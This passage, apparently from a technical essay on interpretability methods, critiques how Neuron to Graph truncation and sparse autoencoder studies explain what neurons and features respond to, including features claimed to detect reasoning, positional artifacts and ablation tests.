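2. In each of the other ten, find the pivot token. Starting from the pivot alone, add the tokens before it one at a time until the activation there is at least half its value in the full text.
3. Replace each token of the shortened text in turn with a padding token, and measure how far the activation at the pivot falls.
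4. Replace each important token before the pivot with other words that a second language model, DistilBERT, considers likely in that place. Keep a new text if its activation is more than half that of the shortened text.
5. Turn every text into a path that runs backwards from the pivot. Important tokens stay in the path, and each of the others becomes a wildcard that matches any one token. Store the activation with the path, and merge paths that begin in the same way.
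6. In a new text, compare each token and the ones before it with the stored paths. If a path matches, predict its stored activation.

The importance of token k in step 3 is

I(k) = 1 − (activation with token k masked) / (activation before masking)

Foote and colleagues' first paper defines a token's importance as 1 minus the ratio of the activation with that token masked to the original activation. If masking a token lowers the activation from 5 to 1, its importance is 0.8. Their second paper inverts the ratio, which would give −4 and is clearly a misprint.

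The first paper used a threshold of 0.75, so a token counts as important only if masking it removes about three-quarters of the activation. A token responsible for half of the activation becomes a wildcard. Even the token that makes step 2 stop can fall below the threshold. Suppose the activation builds up gradually, and adding the last token raises it from 0.48 to 0.52 of its original value. Step 2 stops because of that token, but if masking it has the same effect as removing it, its importance is only 1 − 0.48/0.52, or about 0.08.

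The substitutions loosen the standard further. A shortened text may have only half the original activation, and substituting a word may halve that again, to a quarter of the original value.

When a neuron follows a simple rule about nearby words, its graph is easy to read. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fires on "except" after a word such as "everyone", and its graph links "except" to the words that can come before it. Building graphs for all the neurons took about 48 hours on a single graphics card.

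### How well the graphs predict firing

Foote and colleagues count a neuron as firing on a token if its activation there is more than half its highest activation in the training data. Precision is the share of the graph's predicted firings that actually occur, and recall is the share of actual firings that the graph predicts.

They compared the graphs with two simple lookup tables built from the same ten texts. The first records the highest activation seen on each token and predicts that value for the token whatever comes before it. The second does the same but also requires the five preceding tokens to match. The results table shows precision followed by recall.

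| Layer | Neuron to Graph | Token lookup | Token and five before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67, 0.84 | 0.45, 0.89 | 0.97, 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64, 0.82 | 0.36, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.75 | 0.29, 0.85 | 0.93, 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.71 | 0.23, 0.82 | 0.91, 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.22, 0.78 | 0.89, 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38, 0.68 | 0.20, 0.81 | 0.86, 0.26 |

Comparing the graphs with the token lookup shows how much knowing the context helps. In layer 0, the graphs raise precision from 0.45 to 0.67 and lose only five points of recall. In layer 5, they raise precision from 0.20 to 0.38 and lose 13 points of recall, and more than 60% of their predicted firings are still wrong.

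The lookup's recall is also roughly the upper limit on the graphs' recall, because step 4 replaces context words but not the pivot. A graph can therefore hardly predict firing on a word that never activated the neuron in the ten training texts. About a fifth of the firings in layer 5 were on such words. More training texts would help with these firings, but a better way of shortening the texts would not.

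The six-token lookup makes the opposite error, missing activations because exact sequences of six tokens seldom recur. When it does predict firing, it is nearly always right. The graphs drop tokens judged irrelevant and add substitutes, which raises recall in layer 0 from 0.13 to 0.84. Precision falls from 0.97 to 0.67, so some of the dropped context must have mattered.

This lookup's recall doubles in layer 5. Foote and colleagues suggest that later neurons need longer and more specific contexts, but that alone wouldn't make the same six tokens recur in the test texts. Recall could also be higher because the top texts for later neurons contain more standard wording. The first paper shows a layer 3 neuron that responds to software licences, which repeat the same phrases.

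The first paper also reports that, for 50 random neurons per layer, the graphs were right 99% or 100% of the time about when a neuron would not fire. But if a neuron fires on five tokens in a text of 1,024, a graph that wrongly predicts firing on 1% of the other tokens makes about ten false predictions. Even if it also predicts all five real firings, its precision is only one third.

The test texts come from the same top 20 as the training texts, so all are known to activate the neuron strongly. Most text doesn't, so precision is probably lower on ordinary text, where a loose pattern has more chances to match by accident and there are fewer real firings to find.

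### Activation as a function of context length

A shortened text shows only where the activation first reached the threshold. Foote and colleagues also plot the whole curve A(m), the activation at the pivot when m tokens of context remain before it. Step 2 finds the smallest m for which A(m) is at least half of the full value.

The average curve over 100 neurons per layer is flatter in later layers, which means those neurons need more context to reach the same share of their activation. The average curves are smooth, but a single neuron's curve typically jumps at particular tokens.

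The curve for the reptile neuron in layer 4 jumps each time the token "idae" enters the context. The table gives invented numbers for a similar curve.

| Text kept | Share of full activation |
|---|---|
| Pivot alone | 0.05 |
| "category: reptiles" | 0.35 |
| Back to the nearest "idae" | 0.60 |
| Back to the second "idae" | 0.80 |
| Back to the third "idae" | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the search stops at the nearest "idae", and the neuron seems to need a category label and one family name. A threshold of 0.3 leaves only the label, and a threshold of 0.9 leaves the label and three family names. Unlike any of these fragments, the curve suggests that the neuron may be adding up evidence that the text is a catalogue of reptiles.

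Foote and colleagues leave wildcards out of their drawings, so their drawing of the real neuron's graph shows "idae" but not its distance from the label. They see this as an advantage, since the distance varies. But the stored paths contain one wildcard for each skipped token, so they match only distances that occurred in the training examples. The drawing therefore describes this neuron better than the stored paths, which were used to calculate the precision and recall figures.

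### A neuron that responds to repetition

Foote and colleagues searched all their graphs for tokens that appeared both as a pivot and as context, and found a neuron that responds to many apparently unrelated tokens, as long as they are part of a repeated sequence of the form "ab … ab". The neuron may be connected to induction heads, parts of a model that detect repeated sequences. If a text contains "abc" and later "ab", an induction head makes "c" a more likely prediction.

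Suppose such a neuron fires at the end of "green lamp stood near the green lamp". Truncation has to keep all seven words, because the repetition isn't complete without the first "green". Masking shows that "stood", "near" and "the" don't matter. The path is then "green lamp", three wildcards, and "green lamp" again.

Every word in that path is correct, but someone who read only that path would think the neuron has something to do with green lamps, and would not expect it to fire on "old door fell off the old door". Covering the rule would take a separate path for each ordered pair of tokens at each distance, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion such pairs.

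Substituting likely words doesn't help here, because the program replaces only one token at a time. If it changes the first "green" to "red", "red lamp" and "green lamp" no longer match, so the neuron should respond less and the program will probably discard the new text. To find a relation between two positions, a researcher has to change both together. A researcher could test for the relation directly by inserting the same random pair of tokens twice, at various distances, and comparing the neuron's activation with its activation when the second pair differs from the first.

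Foote and colleagues noticed the pattern because the graph combined many texts whose words had nothing else in common. They could find evidence for the rule only by comparing fragments.

### What truncation leaves out

Truncation leaves out all the words before the point where the activation first crosses the threshold. Those words may increase the activation, as the second and third "idae" do in the table, or reduce it.

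For example, a hypothetical neuron has an activation of 4 on "bank" alone, 0 if "river" comes earlier in the text, and 3 if both "river" and "loan" come earlier. Its activation on "The loan for the river cruise came from the bank" is therefore 3. Truncation starts with "bank" alone, gets 4, and stops, so the neuron seems to respond to a single word. But "loan" is necessary in the full sentence, because deleting it would lower the activation to 0.

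In this example, the shortened text activates the neuron more than the full text does, which is a clue that the discarded text contains a suppressor. Step 2 checks only that the activation is high enough, so the program accepts the fragment without reporting the increase. Reporting the ratio of the two activations along with the fragment would take no extra work. The ratio won't reveal every suppressor, because the discarded text may also contain words that raise the activation by as much as the suppressor lowers it.

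Leaving suppressors out of the graphs also makes neurons harder to compare. Foote and colleagues found 60 pairs of neurons whose graphs shared more than 90% of both their pivots and their context tokens. One neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4 had the same graph, and Foote and colleagues describe their behavior as identical. They may be right, but the graphs mainly show what activates the neurons, so two neurons with the same graph could still differ in what suppresses them. The two groups of cells that Tsunoda and colleagues recorded had the same critical feature, but only one group stopped responding when a curved line was present.

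Gaps are a smaller problem, because masking turns irrelevant tokens inside the fragment into wildcards. But masking applies only to tokens that truncation has kept. If two distant words each add a little to the activation, and the words near the pivot are enough to cross the threshold, truncation removes both distant words before step 3.

The method begins with the 20 texts that activate the neuron most, so it can't find a second subject that produces only moderate activations. The first paper acknowledges this limit. Researchers have no list of what the search missed for a real neuron, but they can measure such omissions by running truncation on units with known rules.

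### Moving the pivot to the start of the text

Truncation also changes the pivot's position. A token that was 600th in the original text becomes sixth if only five tokens are left before it, so any change in activation may come from the new position rather than the missing words.

The first position is unusual in many language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, reports that the internal activity of GPT-2 small was more than ten times as large at the first token as at other tokens, except in the earliest layers and the last. Attention from later tokens seems to go to the first one by default when no other token is particularly relevant.

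In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied very large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few tokens. They calculated how much of the total variance in a middle layer's activity lay along the single direction of greatest variation, then repeated the calculation without the first position.

| Model | All positions | Without the first |
|---|---|---|
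| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a start token | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without one | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

At most 128 of the 9,811 tokens in the GPT-2 sample were in first position, but these tokens, about 1% of the total, made one direction dominate the variance of the whole sample. This is good evidence that, for GPT-2, truncating a text to the pivot alone puts the pivot in a very abnormal position.

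Llama normally adds a special token at the start of every text. If a researcher keeps that token during truncation, the pivot never occupies the unusual first position. This is an easy way to reduce the problem for Llama, though it doesn't remove other effects of position.

In the last three rows, leaving out the first position is not enough to remove the large values, so these must occur at other positions too. The first position may still be abnormal. In these models, shortening a text might remove a token with extreme values or create a new one.

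Delisle and Tan also tested how much this dominant component depends on position. They replaced its value at each token with its average at that position, and measured the error in the model's next-token predictions. In GPT-2, the error rose from 3.929 to 3.933, compared with 4.728 when they used one average for all positions. In Llama, it stayed at 2.600, compared with 4.610 with a single average. So in these two models, position determines nearly everything about this component that matters for predicting the next token. In Qwen, the position averages raised the error from 2.578 to 4.437, so something besides position also matters in that model.

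These results come from ordinary texts and describe a layer's activity as a whole. They make it plausible that truncating a text changes a neuron's activation, but they don't show by how much. Models usually rescale a token's numbers before passing them to the neurons in each layer. One enormous value can therefore shrink all the others, which might weaken the activation of a neuron that depends on them. The results also aren't direct evidence about Foote and colleagues' six-layer model.

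Some sparse autoencoder features respond to a token's position in the text. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active features for GPT-2 small, using texts of 64 tokens. One feature's activation rose throughout the text. Another was strongest early in the text, apart from the first token. A third had a value between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token and much smaller, apparently meaningless values elsewhere.

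Truncation would misrepresent the first and third of these. If the rising feature's activation grew steadily, the truncated text would have to be about half as long as the original to reach half the activation, so it might contain 30 words, none of which matters. Cutting a text down to any word on which the first-token feature was weakly active would make that word the first token and give a value near 14.7, so each such word would seem sufficient alone.

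Gao and colleagues check for such effects by adding a padding token at the beginning to see whether it affects the feature. A researcher can also keep the pivot in place by replacing the earlier words with neutral text of the same length instead of deleting them. The neutral text may affect the component too, but if deletion and replacement lead to the same fragment, position probably isn't the explanation.

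### Broad explanations of autoencoder features

Gao and colleagues used a modified version of Neuron to Graph to evaluate their autoencoders. They wanted to measure precision, but the usual approach has a large model such as GPT-4 read an explanation and predict the activation on every token, which took too much compute. Matching patterns of tokens takes much less.

Gao and colleagues worried mainly that an explanation can be too broad and still score well. In an example from earlier work at OpenAI, a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicts firing on every "stop" has excellent recall because it includes all the real cases, but poor precision because people use "stop" in many other ways. The automated score in use at the time depended mostly on recall. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features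 become more specific.

Truncation can make the same mistake. It keeps "don't" only if "stop" alone produces less than half of the original activation. If "stop" alone produces 55%, the fragment is just "stop", and a reader will infer the overly broad explanation.

For each feature, Gao and colleagues randomly chose up to 16 tokens on which it was active to build the graph, and used another 16 to measure recall. Random sampling includes weaker activations, which Foote and colleagues' top 20 texts mostly leave out. Gao and colleagues then found the shortest text that kept half the activation and tested which tokens they could replace with padding.

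Results varied greatly between features. One feature's graph has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it is almost always right when it predicts an activation but misses 44% of activations. Another has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, so most of its predictions are wrong and it misses nearly all activations. Features in earlier layers were easier to describe with token patterns, as in the six-layer model.

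Gao and colleagues also tested the graphs on GPT-2. They replaced the real feature activations with the graphs' predictions, reconstructed the model's internal activity from them, and measured how well the model then predicted the next token. This test is demanding because missed firings and false alarms both make the reconstruction worse. The graphs preserved more of the model's performance than explanations based only on pairs of neighboring tokens did. But Gao and colleagues conclude that the method can capture only very simple patterns, and that 64 tokens may be too few to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

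### Features of whole reasoning steps

In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Neuron to Graph to features that describe a whole step in a written solution instead of a single token. Their autoencoder reconstructs each step from a few active features and all the earlier steps, so the features need to contain only what is new in the current step.

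They tried three limits on how active the features could be. The loosest limit, 10, gave the best match between the graphs and the features of a small Qwen model. The table gives precision followed by recall.

| Text | Limit of 10 | Limit of 5 | Limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79%, 80% | 59%, 63% | 46%, 63% |
| Harder mathematics (Numina) | 74%, 72% | 53%, 61% | 52%, 83% |
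| Programming (OpenCodeInstruct) | 70%, 83% | 42%, 55% | 33%, 42% |

Yang and colleagues say the scores are lower because a tight limit forces several ideas into one feature, which puts the patterns for each idea in the same graph.

The best scores cannot be fairly compared with the much worse scores for the six-layer model. Solutions to school mathematics problems use a narrow range of phrases, so patterns of words should predict more there than in general text. The features are also active very often. On GSM8K, an average of 29% of the Qwen features were active in each step, and the overlap between different steps (the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either) was 0.67. If two steps have equally many active features, about 80% of those active in one are also active in the other.

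For a feature active in 80% of steps, a pattern that matched every step would have 80% precision and 100% recall. Gao and colleagues warn that features active almost everywhere are trivially easy to explain. The effect on Yang and colleagues' averages depends on how many features are this common and how much weight they get. Comparing the results with a baseline that always predicts firing would show how large this effect is.

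They next asked Gemini 3 Pro to label each set of patterns in three to six words, and grouped similar labels. On GSM8K, 40% of the patterns for a small Llama model fell under "reasoning", compared with 20% for Qwen. They take this as a sign that Llama gives more weight to the explicit chain of thought. But the labels summarize patterns of words, so the figures may only reflect differences in the phrases that activate the features. One way to test this would be to insert those phrases into text that contains no reasoning.

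### Testing on other collections of text

A graph can predict a component's activations well on one collection of text and still describe the component wrongly. The best-known evidence comes from BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took several collections of text and looked at the sentences in each that most strongly activated single neurons. A neuron that seemed to encode one simple concept in one collection could respond to different concepts in another. The same was true of weighted sums of several neurons' activations.

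Bolukbasi and colleagues give two reasons why readers can see different themes in the same direction of BERT's internal representations across different collections of text. First, any common collection covers only a narrow part of the sentences that are possible in English. Second, BERT tends to represent sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest in any one direction are likely to resemble each other. A reader will then see a theme among them even if the direction doesn't correspond to that theme. In another collection, different sentences lie furthest in that direction, so they suggest a different theme.

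Each of their neurons was one number in the list that represents a whole sentence in BERT's last layer. Foote and colleagues measured neurons at individual tokens in a different kind of model, so the effect may be weaker or stronger there. But Neuron to Graph makes the same selection in step 1, and holding back ten of the 20 texts can't reveal the problem, because all 20 come from the extreme end of the same collection.

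Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using more than one dataset. A graph makes this fairly easy because it gives a definite prediction for every token of any text. For the reptile neuron, useful texts would include zoology papers, which are full of family names but have no category labels, and shop catalogs, which have category labels but no reptiles.

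## Sparse autoencoder features said to detect reasoning

Many recent language models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and some sparse autoencoder features fire much more on this text than on ordinary prose. Several research groups have taken such features to represent reasoning itself. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes features of DeepSeek-R1 that the company links to backtracking, or giving up one line of thought and trying another. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues searched a smaller DeepSeek-R1 model for features tied to words typical of reasoning. Their institute, AIRI, gives "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples.

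A feature that only detects the word "wait" would also fire more on reasoning than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to distinguish such features from ones that detect reasoning. They put a suspected trigger into text that contains no reasoning and checked whether the feature started to fire, rather than deleting text until it stopped.

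### Inserting a few tokens

They used two collections of reasoning text. One has detailed solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and the other has 6,000 general questions answered with explicit reasoning. For comparison they used general web text. They drew 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then calculated Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

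d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature's activation averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on other text, with a spread of 2.5, its d is (6 − 4) / 2.5 = 0.8. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates.

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens, pairs and triples on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of the tokens, two of the pairs or one of the triples into 500 web texts. They used eight ways of inserting them, such as putting the tokens at the start or scattering them through the text. They then calculated a second d to compare the altered texts with untouched ones, and classified the feature by its result under the most effective of the eight ways. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates fell into each class in the 14 main configurations, each combining one model,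 one layer and one reasoning collection.

| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens | Candidates out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more | 23–66 |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16 |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25 |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 10–55 |

The paper's main result is that the first three classes together make up 45–90% of the candidates. Another eight configurations, with three more models and two other ways of ranking candidates, widen the range to 43–96%. The strength of the effect also varies, and in the two Gemma 2 models only 1–8% of candidates were in the top class.

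The headline figure overstates the effect because it includes the weak class. If activations were normally distributed with equal spread, a text with the inserted tokens would activate the feature more strongly than one without them only 56% of the time at a d of 0.2, and 71% of the time at 0.8. For one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, the average activation rose from 417 to 550 after insertion, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

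Ma and colleagues compared the altered texts with untouched ones, not with texts that had three unrelated tokens inserted, so some of the effect may come from the disruption of inserting any tokens. In that same Gemma 3 layer, putting the tokens at the start of the text worked best for 70% of features, and activations near the start can be abnormal for reasons unrelated to the words. Inserting random tokens in the same places would show how much of the effect comes from disruption and position.

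### Counterexamples written by a language model

The context-dependent features went through a second stage, with at most 20 from each configuration. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it strongly. Gemini proposed a description of what the feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- A text without reasoning that fits the description. It counted if the activation exceeded half of the feature's highest value on reasoning text.
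- A paraphrase of a reasoning text that had activated the feature. It counted if the activation fell below 5% of that highest value.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once three of each kind had succeeded. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature. To qualify, a feature had to respond to reasoning much more than to other text, stay inactive on phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and keep firing when the wording changed. None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the other eight qualified.

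Feature 1123 in layer 22 of the smaller Gemma 3 model, for example, fires on a passage in which the writer works out how many stickers Jane has left. It also fires on a passage in which someone "first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans". But it does not fire on a version of the sticker problem that contains the sentence "Jane starts with 7 and gives away 4" and the subtraction, but not the word "I". Gemini concluded that the feature detects a style of writing that combines "I", words like "first" and "next", and adverbs like "effectively" and "thoroughly".

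The sticker and coffee bean examples are convincing, but some other counterexamples are weaker. Another text that activates feature 1123 shows a writer considering how to answer a question about AI research. Its supposed paraphrase reports only that generative AI is advancing rapidly. This omits the deliberation, so a reasoning feature arguably shouldn't activate on it. For feature 282, Gemini classified a plan for critiquing a novel as containing no reasoning, though many people would call planning a kind of reasoning.

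The test is also very strict, because a feature fails if a capable language model can fool it three times in each direction in up to 50 attempts. Like the solver's counterexamples to anchors, the texts that fool the feature show that it makes mistakes, but not how often it makes them on ordinary text.

### Why sparsity might favor a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features that detect cues. They describe a model's activity on a reasoning text as

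h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", which appears in every reasoning text with strength a. The term g stands for everything that varies between reasoning texts, and b is its strength. They assume g is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all at right angles to one another and to v₁.

They also assume that the autoencoder already has a perfect feature for each of the k directions. It only has to choose the amounts z₁, …, z_k that minimize

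(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (|z₁| + … + |z_k|)

The number λ is the price of using features. Since the directions are at right angles, each amount can be chosen separately. The best choice is to move the true amount toward zero by λ/2, or to use zero if the true amount is smaller than that. If a is larger than λ/2, the cue keeps a − λ/2. Everything else is divided among k − 1 directions, with a typical amount of b/√(k − 1) in each. When there are many directions, nearly all of these amounts are below λ/2 and vanish. The theorem states that the expected squared size of what survives is at most

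b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The table shows exact values for a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, as shares of the original squared size.

| Directions sharing the variable part | Cue kept | Variable part kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 50% |
| 25 | 64% | 15% |
| 100 | 64% | 1% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest amounts.

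The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning texts share nothing except the cue. If the model also had a fixed direction for checking an earlier step, that direction would enter the formula just as the cue does, and the autoencoder would keep it. The theorem explains how an autoencoder can favor a cue over reasoning if reasoning is spread over many directions, but it doesn't show that reasoning is spread that way. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for the experiments. It covers only the choice of amounts, not how an autoencoder learns its features.

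### What a small trigger refutes

If inserting three tokens into a recipe makes a feature fire, the feature doesn't fire only on reasoning. This is enough to reject the simplest reading of the original claim, but it doesn't show that the feature detects only those tokens.

Suppose a hypothetical feature's activation is the sum of two parts: 3 if a text contains "wait" and 3 if the writer gives up a plan. A typical backtracking passage has both, so the activation is 6. Inserting "wait" into a recipe produces an activation of 3, so a researcher would probably classify the feature as token-driven. Yet half of its activation on real backtracking comes from the change of plan. The researcher would have to remove "wait" from the backtracking passage and measure the remaining activation to discover this.

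Ma and colleagues did something similar with paraphrases, but only for the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. They did not paraphrase the reasoning texts for the 45–90% of features that had responded, so those features might respond to reasoning as well as to the tokens.

They say their results concern the claim that a single feature represents only reasoning. The results don't rule out features that mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features. They recommend treating a difference in activation between two collections as a hypothesis to test.

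They also tried to strengthen three top candidates while the larger Gemma 3 model answered questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. At each step they added the feature's direction, scaled to twice its highest activation on reasoning text.

| Feature strengthened | AIME correct | GPQA correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
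| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the features improved the model's answers. This is weak evidence about what they represent, because a change that large might harm the model whatever the feature represents, and the experiment had no unrelated features for comparison. An improvement wouldn't have settled the question either, because strengthening a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer, even if the feature represents only the word.

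Neither Galichin and colleagues nor Goodfire seems to have published a reply. The closest thing is a proposal to look for reasoning in longer stretches of text.

### Features of whole passages

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity at one token at a time. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the average activity over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One type, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the passage's own average. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of a neighboring passage, so it should favor the subject the two passages share over particular words.

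They searched each autoencoder for features that detect five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, planning, and cause and effect. They fixed the feature and its threshold before testing the feature on new texts and rewritten versions of those texts. Some versions expressed the reasoning without the cue words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another." Others used the cue words without the reasoning, as in "Please wait by the entrance."

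With the cue words removed, the best feature for backtracking, the Mean-Chunk feature, still detected 66% of cases, while the features from two kinds of token-level autoencoder detected less than 5%. This supports Ma and colleagues' suspicion about token-level features, but it also suggests that the model contains the information those features miss and that a different autoencoder can capture some of it.

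Wang and colleagues also checked how well feature descriptions predicted the features' activity in complete 128-token passages. In a separate sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of those from Mean-Chunk had a consistent meaning that no simple rule about wording could explain, compared with 17.2% of those from a standard token-level autoencoder.

Deleting text is a poor way to study a feature that depends on an average. Suppose each of 128 tokens contributes 1.2 to a passage-level feature, so the average is 1.2. If deleting the other tokens doesn't change a token's contribution, any single token also averages 1.2. The smallest sufficient input is then one token, perhaps "the", and the order of deletion determines which one is left. A cue word that contributes 10 adds only about 0.08 to the average of a 128-token passage but gives 10 on its own. Replacing words with neutral text of the same length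 avoids this problem. Averaging may also partly explain why isolated cue words can have little effect on passage-level features.

Token-level features can have effects that outlast the token. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the signal in a feature's direction remained some tokens after the feature fired. The signal faded much faster for some features than for others. On average it faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, so part of the remaining signal seems to come from the document's subject.

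They then built an autoencoder in which each feature has a memory:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's new activity at token t, and h(t) is its stored value. The symbol λ now measures persistence and is learned separately for each feature. Most features have a low λ, so their stored values fade quickly. A small group with high λ retains information about the context, such as the current subject.

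Truncation would misdescribe these slow features. If λ is 0.99 and a(t) is the same at every token, the stored value takes 69 tokens to reach half of its eventual level. A search for the shortest context that produces half the activation would return about 69 tokens whatever the words were, because that length reflects the feature's memory rather than a phrase it detects.

### Trying every token in the vocabulary

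Inserted triggers and reduced texts are both limited because they come from texts the researcher already has. Liu and colleagues avoided this with short-context probing. They placed each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in a Gemma 2 model's vocabulary after the start token and recorded which ones activated a feature.

One feature in layer 18 did not activate on any of them. The program that chose the tests then put "Despite" before each of 50,000 randomly sampled tokens, and four of these pairs activated the feature. With the full vocabulary, 39 pairs did. The strongest activations were 9.75, with "soundness", and 9.06, with "flawless". "Soundness" had no effect without "Despite", so the two words clearly interact, and a researcher who tested only single words would have concluded that the feature never activates. The trigger is also narrow, since 39 tokens are about 0.015% of the vocabulary.

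Scanning the vocabulary can also correct a description based on too few examples. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes texts on which features fire, had 45 examples for another layer 18 feature, most of them showing it firing on "the". The scan found 22 tokens that activated it, none of which appeared in those examples. They included "InThe", the Italian "nella" and "nel", which mean "in the", and related forms in several other languages. For a feature in layer 6, the token that produced the strongest activation overall was "endforeach", a programming keyword that was also missing from the published examples. It ranked first in five of the six short contexts that Liu and colleagues tried and second in the other.

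For a single feature, the scan processes 87% fewer tokens than the collection of text behind Neuronpedia's examples contains, even including an average share of the follow-up tests. For 100 features it processes 86% more, because the program runs the follow-up tests separately for each feature. Descriptions that started from the scan were slightly less accurate (88.5%) than those that started from published examples (91.4%). The scan is therefore useful alongside ordinary texts but a poor substitute for them, especially for features that need a long context.

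### Reading the weights

Researchers can check a feature without any text by examining its weights. A sparse autoencoder stores two lists of weights for each feature. The encoder's list determines what activates the feature, and the decoder's list determines what the feature adds to the model's activity. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares both lists with the model's vocabulary.

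For the input side, they take each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model, multiply each number by the matching one in the encoder's list, and add up the products. A high total suggests that the token switches the feature on. For the output side, they do the same with the decoder's list and the numbers the model uses to score possible next tokens. If "wait" and its variants had the highest input totals for a supposed backtracking feature, the weights would support the conclusion drawn from inserting "wait" into other text.

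The check works only for some features. Liu and Deng count a ranking as meaningful if its top ten tokens resemble one another in spelling and in the model's representation, and if a few tokens dominate the scores. In two Gemma 2 models, an average of 24% to 26% of features had output rankings that met these conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, meaningful input rankings were common in the first layers but almost absent after the first third of the model, as expected, since by then the model has changed the tokens' original representations considerably. Many of the features that Ma and colleagues tested come from middle or late layers, where the absence of a clear input ranking would be weak evidence about what a feature detects.

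A feature can also affect the model without promoting any particular output token. Liu and Deng calculate how a feature changes the next layer's attention queries and which earlier tokens receive attention. A feature that mainly directs attention may have no recognizable words among the tokens that activate it or the tokens it promotes.

The test of the output rankings set features to zero on real text and measured how much the score of each feature's top token changed. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, the score changed more than when a comparable feature without a meaningful ranking was set to zero. Setting a feature to zero shows only what it contributes after it has fired, so the input ranking needs a different test, such as changing the token and checking whether the feature still fires.

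### Removing features that detect one token

Single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, are the clearest cases for comparing triggers with effects, but they are rare. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 364 among about 295,000 features in GPT-2 small, and 91% of the 364 were in the first layer.

To test whether models use such features, the researchers ran a larger experiment on several models and sets of autoencoders. They selected features whose decoder direction was unusually close to one token's embedding, subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it fired, and measured the model's score for that token. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer, the score fell significantly more than when they removed random features of similar strength. Some drop is expected because they chose the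 features for pointing toward the token. But in eight of nine further tests, the drop was also larger than for other features that pointed toward a token about as closely.

These results make a one-word trigger more informative. If a feature fires on a word by itself and removing the feature lowers the model's score for that word, both tests link the feature to that word, though neither rules out other triggers. Removing features from early layers mostly disrupted the layers that followed, while removing them from late layers changed the output more directly.

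In two Llama-based models with LlamaScope autoencoders, removing a feature usually lowered the token's score but rarely changed its rank much. Cho and colleagues ranked all tokens by how strongly the same layer's activity pointed toward them. After the removal, the token's rank stayed within about twice its original value for 96–98% of features, compared with 62–71% for Gemma 2 models with GemmaScope autoencoders. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how each collection of autoencoders was trained, but the language models also differed, so this comparison can't separate the two causes.

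They interpret the high LlamaScope figures as redundancy, meaning that other features carry the same information. This redundancy among components is easy to confuse with redundancy among inputs, as when a text mentions both "Paris" and "the Eiffel Tower" and either would activate the same feature. With redundancy among components, two features might both fire on "Paris". Deleting the word stops both from firing, but if a researcher removes only one feature, the model can still get the information from the other, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the removed feature.

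To find redundant inputs, a researcher has to delete both phrases from the text and watch the feature. More deletions can't reveal redundant components such as the second feature. To find those, the researcher has to remove both features and watch the model's output, a test that can't reveal the second phrase.

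## Four artificial units with known rules, reduced by each method

With an artificial unit, unlike a real neuron, the rule is known in advance, so any mistake in the reduction is easy to see.
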